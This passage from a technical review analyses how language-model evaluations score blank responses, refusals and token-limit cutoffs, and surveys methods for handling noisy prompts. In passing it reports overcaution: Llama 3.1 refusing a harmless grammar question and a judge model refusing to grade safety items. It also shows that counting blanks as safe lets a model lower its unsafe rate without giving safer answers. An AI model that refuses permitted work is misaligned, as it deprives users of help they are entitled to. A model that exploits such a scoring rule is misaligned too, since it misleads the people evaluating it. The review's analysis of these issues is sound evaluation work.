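Of the exclusions in the second row, dropping the 23 questions that always failed raises Reasoning's score only from 19.3% to about 21.5%. The rest of the increase comes from dropping the failed versions of the other 199 questions. Instruct's 28.3% still includes its responses to those versions, so the two models were not scored on quite the same prompts. A fairer comparison would score Instruct on only the 1,374 prompts that Reasoning answered.

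To match Instruct over all 222 questions, Reasoning would have needed to average about 24% on its missing answers (the 8.6-point gap divided by the 35.5% of answers that were missing). Instruct averaged about 24% on the 23 questions that Reasoning never answered, and Reasoning averaged 29.8% on the prompts it did answer. So if every response had been readable, the two models might well have scored about the same.

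Instruct had a clear lead in the first run, in which neither model had any blanks. That run used different graders and a different temperature for Reasoning, but it is a reason to doubt that Reasoning's answers are better. Under the second run's settings, Instruct was plainly the better choice for a user, because Reasoning returned nothing readable about a third of the time.

The policy on blanks hardly mattered in the first run. To exclude them, the researchers kept only questions for which all 17 models had returned text. The 41 blanks affected 39 questions, so this also discarded 622 readable responses. No model's score changed by more than 1.3 points on the questions that the two runs shared, and the top eight places stayed the same. Claude Fable 5 rose from 72.3% to 73.5%. Dropping only its own six blanks would have given it about 74.3%.

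Gemini 3.1 Pro left nothing blank, but its score fell from 64.4% to 63.4% because the exclusion removed some questions it had answered well. Under this policy, a model's score depends on which other models are in the test.

Refusals also complicate scoring, because they contain text and so count as responses. Llama 3.1 refused to answer a question that asked only about the grammar of the phrase "sexless marriages". When the researchers also removed the two questions that had drawn explicit refusals, the leading scores fell by less than half a point. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to an altered speech from *Hamlet* with advice for someone in a suicidal crisis. This didn't answer the question, but software that counts only blanks and refusals would miss it.

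Failures can also make graders look more consistent. Two language models graded the reworded responses and agreed on 66.5% of them, but this figure includes the failures, which automatically received a zero from both. Without the failures, they agreed on 65.7%. The difference is small here but would be much larger in a test of Ministral Reasoning alone.

### Recording how a response ended before grading it

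Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, propose keeping two separate records. The first, the execution state, covers how the response ended, whether it shows an answer, whether the software could read that answer, and how long the response was. The second holds the grade, the grading method, and a note of which answers the grader checked. The tester fixes the first record before any grading, so changing the grader can't alter the count of missing answers.

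They tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 maths problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens:

| Execution state and grade | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the limit without an answer | 49 | 5 |
| Hit the limit after giving an answer | 1 | 0 |
| Ended without a readable answer | 3 | 2 |
| Ended with a wrong answer | 24 | 68 |
| Ended with a correct answer | 373 | 225 |
| Total | 450 | 300 |

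Most of the 49 responses were probably not empty in the sense used here. Reasoning was switched off and the prompt asked the model to show its working first, so a user would have seen a calculation that stopped before reaching a result.

By these grades, Qwen's accuracy was 82.9% and DeepSeek's was 75.0%. About 64% of Qwen's failures hit the token limit without an answer, compared with 7% of DeepSeek's. A higher limit could help with unfinished responses, but not with completed wrong answers. When the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek, all five of its unfinished responses reached an answer, and three were correct. They didn't repeat the maths test at the higher limit for Qwen, so it is unclear how many of its 49 unfinished responses would have reached an answer. On a multiple-choice science test, none of the 750 responses under the 2,048-token limit was cut off.

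The grades were unreliable. The software graded answers by fixed rules, and a panel of three language models reviewed 164 answers the software had rejected, including some from the runs with the higher limit. The panel unanimously judged 118 of them correct. With those corrections, DeepSeek went from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead.

Yang and Hou warn that the panel checked only 24 of Qwen's 77 failures but 70 of DeepSeek's 75. This difference matters less than it seems, because 49 of Qwen's 53 unchecked failures had no answer to check. The other four could raise Qwen's accuracy by at most 0.9 points, which would leave DeepSeek ahead.

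If we drop the responses that hit the limit without an answer, the order reverses again, and Qwen leads by about two points even with the corrected grades. The counts in the table show that the ranking depends on both the grader and the token limit, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Collecting these counts requires little more than saving the stop reason and the parser's output.

These maths problems contained no typos, but the same record would suit a test of noisy input. If noise lowered accuracy, the counts would show whether the model gave more wrong answers or finished fewer responses.

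### When a blank counts as safe

Empty responses usually lower a model's score in tests of answer quality, but they can raise it in safety tests because a blank contains nothing harmful. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, collected 37,660 responses from four models to risky questions in Chinese. They labelled the three empty responses safe, but noted that this doesn't make an empty response helpful or desirable.

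Three responses make no practical difference to those results, but the same rule could badly distort a test with more failures. If a share $c$ of a model's responses contain an answer, a share $u$ of those answers are unsafe, and blanks count as safe, then

$$\text{unsafe-response rate} = c \times u$$

On the altered questions in that study, which disguised the risky request, the models' unsafe rates ranged from 11.7% to 30.1%. The worst model could have matched the best by returning nothing 61% of the time, if the blanks fell at random. A tight token limit could cause that many blanks, lowering the unsafe rate without making the model's answers safer.

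*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite rule and counts a response that chooses neither option as a failure. Its scenarios ask a model to choose between an action that meets a business goal and one that avoids harm. In one set, the harm is to people, and the safe action is correct. In the other, the harm is to cheap furniture and similar objects, and the model should pursue the goal. The rule applies to both sets, on the grounds that a safe option was always available.

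Gemini 2.5 Pro was run both with its reasoning limited to 128 tokens and without that limit. The first two rows are published scores. The last two are estimates that exclude responses with no choice, assuming these were equally common in both sets.

| Measure | 128-token limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided harm to people | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| Pursued the goal when only objects were at risk | 48.4% | 84.6% |
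| Avoided harm to people, choices only | about 62% | about 56% |
| Pursued the goal, choices only | about 87% | about 85% |

With the limit, 44.5% of the responses contained no choice, compared with 0.2% without it. The paper advises caution about the limited version for this reason. However, the estimates don't support the paper's suggestion that deeper reasoning can help models with ethical dilemmas. When the limited version made a choice, it chose at least as well as the unlimited version, so the published gap seems to come almost entirely from missing answers. These were probably not refusals, since a search for phrases such as "cannot choose" found none in the limited version's responses.

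Neither rule is satisfactory, because a blank response is not evidence of caution or recklessness. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) argue similarly in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that testers of models that answer from supplied documents should distinguish a model that is unwilling to help with a harmful request from one that couldn't find the information. In their test, Ministral-3-8B answered 26.0% of harmful questions accurately without documents, but only 0.9% when it received random, irrelevant ones. This drop doesn't show that the irrelevant documents made the model less willing to help.

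An empty response caused by a token limit is a failure to answer, and the same model might have written something harmful with a higher limit. A safety report should therefore give separate percentages for safe answers, unsafe answers and responses with no answer, so that readers can calculate the score under whichever rule they prefer.

### When the judge gives no answer

The model that grades the responses can also fail to answer. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score responses from 1 to 10 in a set of tasks that included six safety items. Claude refused to score responses to two of the six, whatever they said. The requests themselves succeeded, so the software raised no error and averaged the remaining four scores.

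The team found the same problem in all eight of its earlier reports that had used this test. The published averages were correct for four items, but readers couldn't tell that the averages didn't cover six.

With only six items, the two missing scores could easily reverse the models' order. The new model averaged 9.00 on the four graded items, and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Each missing score could be anything from 1 to 10, so the six-item average lies between 6.3 and 9.3 for the new model and between 6.8 and 9.8 for the competitor.

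The researchers changed their software to print the number of graded items beside each average and to count the judge's refusals for each model. They recommend that anyone using a model to judge sensitive material also record its refusals item by item. In a test with noisy input, this record would show whether the judge refuses more often when the message it reads is garbled. A person can then grade the items the judge refused.

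### A report with the numbers filled in

The example below uses invented data. A tester has sent one model 200 questions, each in a clean version and four misspelled ones, and graded every response as correct or incorrect. The first table gives the settings:

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Noise type and rate | Keyboard typos in 10% of words |
| Check of the noise | A reader recovered the request from 97 of 100 noisy messages |
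| Runs | Two per wording, at a temperature of 1 |
| Token limit | 2,048, including hidden reasoning |
| Retries | None in the main results |
| Grading | One judge model, which saw the clean question |
| Judge refusals | 3 of 1,928 answers, which a person then graded |

The second table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals come from resampling whole questions.

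| Result | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 1,600 |
| Ended with an answer | 392 | 1,536 |
| Ended with a default or irrelevant reply | 4 | 16 |
| Hit the token limit with no visible text | 4 | 40 |
| Blocked by a filter | 0 | 8 |
| Empty for any other reason | 0 | 0 |
| No answer, all causes | 2.0% (0.5 to 3.8) | 4.0% (2.6 to 5.5) |
| Correct, failures as zeros | 84.0% (79.3 to 88.7) | 78.0% (73.3 to 82.7) |
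| Correct, failures excluded | 85.7% (81.1 to 90.1) | 81.3% (76.7 to 85.7) |
| Wording variance | Not measured | 0.022 |
| Sampling variance | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| Worst wording of each question | Not measured | 62.0% |
| Answered on a rerun at 8,192 tokens | 4 of 4 | 37 of 40 |

Noise lowered accuracy by 6.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) when failures were scored as zero and by 4.5 points (1.6 to 7.4) when they were excluded. The intervals in parentheses are based on the differences within each question. About a quarter of the 6.0-point loss therefore came from responses with no answer, and the rest came from wrong answers. Judging by the rerun, the token limit caused most of the empty responses but not the filter blocks.

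The worst-wording figure is the average, across all questions, of the lowest score among each question's four noisy versions. It shows how badly an unlucky user might fare, but it is somewhat too low because each wording is run only twice, so some of the lowest scores are due to chance. A tester who wants to rely on it should rerun the lowest-scoring wordings and report the new scores.

A row of zeros should still be reported with an upper limit on the failure rate. For the noisy messages, that limit is about 0.2% if all 1,600 responses are independent and 1.5% if such failures depend entirely on the question.

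## Methods that reduce these failures

A developer can edit the message before the model reads it, train the model differently, change how it picks tokens, or change the software that handles its response. Most tests of these methods measured accuracy and didn't count empty responses, so the evidence that the methods reduce empty responses is partly indirect.

### Correcting the message first

The most obvious method is to have a model correct the message before answering it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues at Imperial College London compared this with several alternatives in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025). They used Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 on three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They misspelled some words in the instructions or replaced them with similar ones, but did not change the texts to be classified.

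They measured the share of accuracy that the damage destroyed:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the damaged instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the clean instruction}}$$

| Method | Loss from misspellings | Loss from replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model corrects the instruction once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| The model corrects it up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
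| A model fine-tuned for correction does the same | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training on matching internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Swapping words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

The paper names the fine-tuned corrector as the best method because it reduced the average loss by 59.2%. For misspellings, though, the ordinary model did better, removing about four-fifths of the loss in a single call. The fine-tuned model did better on replaced words. Some of its 2,900 training pairs came from the same collection as the test instructions, which may have helped it. Making the text more predictable made the results worse, presumably because a more common word can have the wrong meaning.

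Agrawal and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits, so their attacks cause larger losses than ordinary typos would. Correction also takes less work in their setting than in a chat, because one corrected instruction can serve thousands of film reviews, whereas each chat message is new and needs its own correction.

Correcting every message can also damage the clean ones. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing, found that models often revised the style of text with no obvious errors, even when the prompt told them not to. Let $n$ be the share of messages that contain noise, $g$ the accuracy gained on those, and $h$ the accuracy lost on the rest. Correcting everything is worthwhile only if

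$$n\,g > (1-n)\,h$$

If 9% of messages contain spelling errors, as in the WhatsApp study, and correction gains 6 points on those messages, a loss of 0.6 points on the clean ones cancels the benefit. It is safer to correct only messages that a spell-checker flags or that have already produced a bad response.

### When the rewrite changes the request

Besides fixing spelling, rewriting can help with messages that are long or disorganised. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases, each as a clinician would and as two different patients might. The patients' versions kept the original facts but were more than twice as long. Eleven open models averaged 64.5% on the clinical versions and 54.7% on the patients' versions.

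The same models then rewrote each account as a clinical summary and answered from the summary. Accuracy on the patients' versions rose to 58.6%, roughly halving the gap. Some of this gain came from showing the models the original exam question along with the summary. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke raised accuracy on the patients' versions by only 0.1 points.

The summaries also contained invented facts. Of those based on patients' accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the account didn't state, and the typical error was eight years. A twelfth model, fine-tuned for medicine, couldn't follow the procedure, and using the method left only 23% of its responses with a readable answer.

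Rewriting a problem to make it shorter can remove facts needed to answer it. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 50 people join a football club, 60 join a table tennis club, and 70 join at least one of the two. The task is to find the probability that a football club member also plays table tennis. The clubs share $50 + 60 - 70 = 40$ members, so the answer is 40/50, or 0.8. The model first answered correctly, but when the researchers asked it to shorten the problem and keep the important numbers, it kept only the final question, made up new membership figures, and answered 1/3.

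Changing a single word can do as much damage. *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG* (2025) reports that a model trying to correct a search for Murdoch's remarried wife changed it to one for his ex-wife. The answer might be accurate for the new question, so a judge that sees only that question would miss the error.

A program can check that every number in the original also appears in the edited version. This would have caught the football error but not the one about Murdoch. A model asked to compare the two versions can miss changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a DeepSeek model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved the same change inside a broader rewrite. When given a checklist, it caught the change in the broader rewrite too. The model that answers should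 also receive the original message so that it can detect discrepancies.

Correcting the input has to be a separate model call, which adds delay and expense. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), rewriting questions improved accuracy, but the gain disappeared when the model rewrote and answered the question in the same prompt.

### Training on many wordings

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, avoids the extra call. This usually means showing the model the same task in several wordings. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) did this for a model that labels the columns of tables. Training on one wording improved the scores but left the model sensitive to new wordings, and training on several made it less sensitive. Using a third of the examples, each in three wordings, worked about as well as using all of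 them in one wording, so the extra variety doesn't have to make training longer.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) asks whether such training reduces the variation between wordings or just raises the average. Sadrieh trains on 48 datasets and tests on 11 datasets of unfamiliar tasks, each with several human-written wordings, and also proposes a new gradient-based training method. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment to each of the model's parameters.

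Different wordings of the same examples can call for opposite adjustments. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings disagreed about the direction for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so part of each adjustment cancels out. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, combines them differently:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each wording.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the numbers in each gradient to zero.
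3. For each parameter, add up the remaining numbers and note whether the total is positive or negative.
4. Average only the numbers with that sign.

Suppose four wordings give one parameter the values 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and the second step keeps all four. Their ordinary average is 0.15. Because their total is positive, Prompt-TIES ignores the two negative values and adjusts the parameter by 0.5, the average of the two positive ones.

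The table gives the average score on the unfamiliar tasks, followed by the wording variance. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer. The variance covers only questions that the model got right in at least one wording, since a model that always fails would otherwise look stable.

| Model | One wording | Mixed wordings | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.482; 0.128 | 0.522; 0.114 | 0.500; 0.067 |
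| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.517; 0.136 | 0.548; 0.124 | 0.541; 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.634; 0.036 | 0.658; 0.031 | 0.643; 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.536; 0.032 | 0.599; 0.033 | 0.550; 0.034 |

(The "one wording" figures are averages of three training runs, each with a different wording.)

Mixing wordings mainly raises the average. It lowers the variance by 9% to 14% in three of the models and slightly increases it in the fourth. Prompt-TIES appears to roughly halve the variance in the two small models. It has much less effect in the two larger ones, for which Sadrieh trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

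Even the result for the small models needs an independent check. Prompt-TIES barely reduced the variance when Sadrieh scored the models by which option they gave the highest probability. On familiar tasks, Llama-3.2-1B had nearly the same average with Prompt-TIES (0.679) as with ordinary averaging of the same gradients (0.678). The probabilities of its first answer token also differed between wordings by the same amount with both methods, 0.0257 on the scale used. Yet the reported variance was 0.030 with ordinary averaging and 0.015 with Prompt-TIES. A model that answers much more consistently should normally show some change in those probabilities, so the variance calculation may contain an error.

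Wording still mattered with every method, and the gap between scores on the best and worst wordings was 34% to 57% of the average score. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, report a similar range of 40% to 57%. They found that using one wording per training batch most reliably improved the score on the worst wording, but they recommend either this method or shuffling all the wordings together. Sadrieh prefers shuffling in the thesis.

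This training also requires access to the model's parameters, and Prompt-TIES has to store a gradient for every wording. Training on several wordings took six to ten hours, using one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. Sadrieh didn't test typos, and training against noise doesn't necessarily help with them. When Labiosa and colleagues tried it, their model became 3.5 points less accurate.

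### Restricting the output

If only a few answers are valid, the software can stop the model from writing anything else. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. At each step, their program takes the probability $p_i$ of every token and subtracts a penalty $\gamma$ from the tokens that aren't on a list of allowed answers:

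$$q_i = \begin{cases} p_i/\tau & \text{if token } i \text{ is allowed}\\ (p_i - \gamma)/\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature setting. The program adds up these scores over all the steps and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose there is only one step, $\tau$ is 1, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.2. A penalty of 0.4 lowers the score of "The" to 0.3, which is still higher than the 0.2 for "B". A penalty of 0.6 lowers it to 0.1, so "B" is chosen instead. A penalty of 1 effectively bans "The", because no probability exceeds 1.

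Irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:", reduced Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 43% to zero. Restricting the output and adding an instruction that listed the valid answers brought it back above 40%. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 62% to 34% and recovered to 56% with the same changes.

A score of zero can't come from ordinary wrong answers, because guessing among the five options would earn about 20%. The scoring required an exact match, so Gemma was probably writing its answers in a format that didn't match, or writing something else entirely. The restriction therefore seems to have fixed the format of Gemma's answers more than its understanding of the questions. A more flexible parser might have recovered some of the lost points without changing the model's output.

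The calculation takes little compute but, like the POSIX index, it needs token probabilities. It also suits only questions with short answers that the developer can list in advance.

A minimum length is a looser restriction that works for open questions. The software gives the end token a probability of zero until the response has, say, five tokens, and scales up the other probabilities to compensate:

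$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)}{1 - P(\text{end})}$$

A minimum length setting blocks the end token until the response is long enough. If the end token had a probability of 0.0001, blocking it hardly changes the other probabilities, and the model writes what it would normally have written. If the end token had a probability of 0.97 because the conversation already looked finished, only very unlikely continuations remain, and the model may add a pointless sentence. A minimum length doesn't help when hidden reasoning has used up the token limit, because the limit, rather than an end token, stopped the output.

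### Why a forced answer can be worse than none

Both restrictions can turn an empty response into a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and 15 incorrectly, and leaves 5 blank. If the software forces an answer and the model guesses, it will get about one of the five right and four wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81% and the blanks disappear from the report, but wrong answers rise from 15 to 19.

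A user can see that a blank response has failed and try again, while a wrong answer looks like any other. The forced answer may also waste a question that the model could have solved. If the five blanks came from a tight token limit and the model does as well on those questions as on the others, a rerun with more room would get about four of them right. (GPT-3.5's extra attempts after paraphrasing a question were mostly wrong, too.)

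Adding "I can't tell" to the allowed answers keeps the output readable without requiring a guess. The tester should still count those replies separately.

### Token limits and stop reasons

Lin and colleagues' results contain some of the clearest evidence for a higher token limit, although their paper is about something else. They ran three models on seven maths tests with limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. These are the average scores for a single attempt:

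| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.4% | 65.2% |

The lower limit probably cut off many responses. Under that limit, Lin and colleagues' method, which uses up to six calls per problem, brought Qwen3-8B to 75.8%. Doubling the limit did as well with one call per problem.

A higher token limit does not lengthen responses that would have finished anyway. The extra tokens come from runaway generations. If one response in 1,000 never stops, raising the limit from 4,000 to 25,000 tokens adds an average of 21 tokens per response, though the user waiting for the runaway response waits much longer.

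The software should also read the stop reason before it shows anything to the user. Depending on the cause, it can raise the limit, change the end of the conversation, retry, or tell the user that a filter blocked the response.

### What a retry can and can't fix

If a model returns an empty response 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, retrying every empty response once reduces the failure rate to $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. This increases the average number of calls by only 5%.

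The calculation changes when some inputs are more likely to fail than others. If input $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the average of these probabilities is $\bar{p}$, the failure rate after one retry is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] = \bar{p}^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

A retry therefore removes failures that are due to chance but not those that belong to particular inputs. All three services in this table start with a failure rate of 5%:

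| Source of the failures | No retry | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 5% of the time | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| One input in ten fails half the time | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| One input in twenty always fails | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The questions in the LALA benchmark that failed in every wording resemble the last row. Greedy decoding has a similar effect, since an identical input should fail in the same way again. A developer can tell which row applies from the share of retries that fail, which would be 5% for the first row, 50% for the second and 100% for the last.

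When a retry keeps failing, something has to change. Lin and colleagues tested a rule for deciding when to rewrite a maths problem. The model solves it twice and returns the answer if both attempts agree. If they disagree, it tries twice more. If the second pair also disagrees, it rewrites the problem and solves the new version once. The researchers compared strategies for Qwen3-8B on olympiad-level problems:

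| Earlier attempts | One attempt | Vote of six attempts | Rewrite, then one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair agreed | 63.4% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Both pairs disagreed | 4.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |

On the hardest problems, six attempts at the original wording were no better than one, but a single rewrite helped considerably. Rewriting made results slightly worse on the easier problems. These results support rewriting only when ordinary attempts have failed. Among the rewritten problems, 2.8% went from a right answer to a wrong one. This fell to 1.4% when the prompt specified a full-length version that kept every detail.

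These results come from the 8,000-token limit, so the method may help partly because a simpler problem needs less reasoning. With the higher limit, its average lead over voting shrank from 6.9 points to 4.2 for Qwen3-8B. A developer who gets an empty response should therefore raise the limit first, then correct the message if the response is still empty.

If the retry also fails, the software can ask the user what they meant. A specific question such as "Did you mean 'How long should I boil an egg?'" takes a second to answer and lets the user catch a faulty correction. The software can also ask before any failure, when two independent corrections of a message give it different meanings. Asking only after a failed retry keeps interruptions rare. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of failing, a service that handles a million messages would ask 2,500 questions instead of 50,000.

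A fixed message such as "Something went wrong, please rephrase" is easier to build. The user learns that the request failed, but the message replaces an empty response with a default one, so a tester should still record that the user got no answer.
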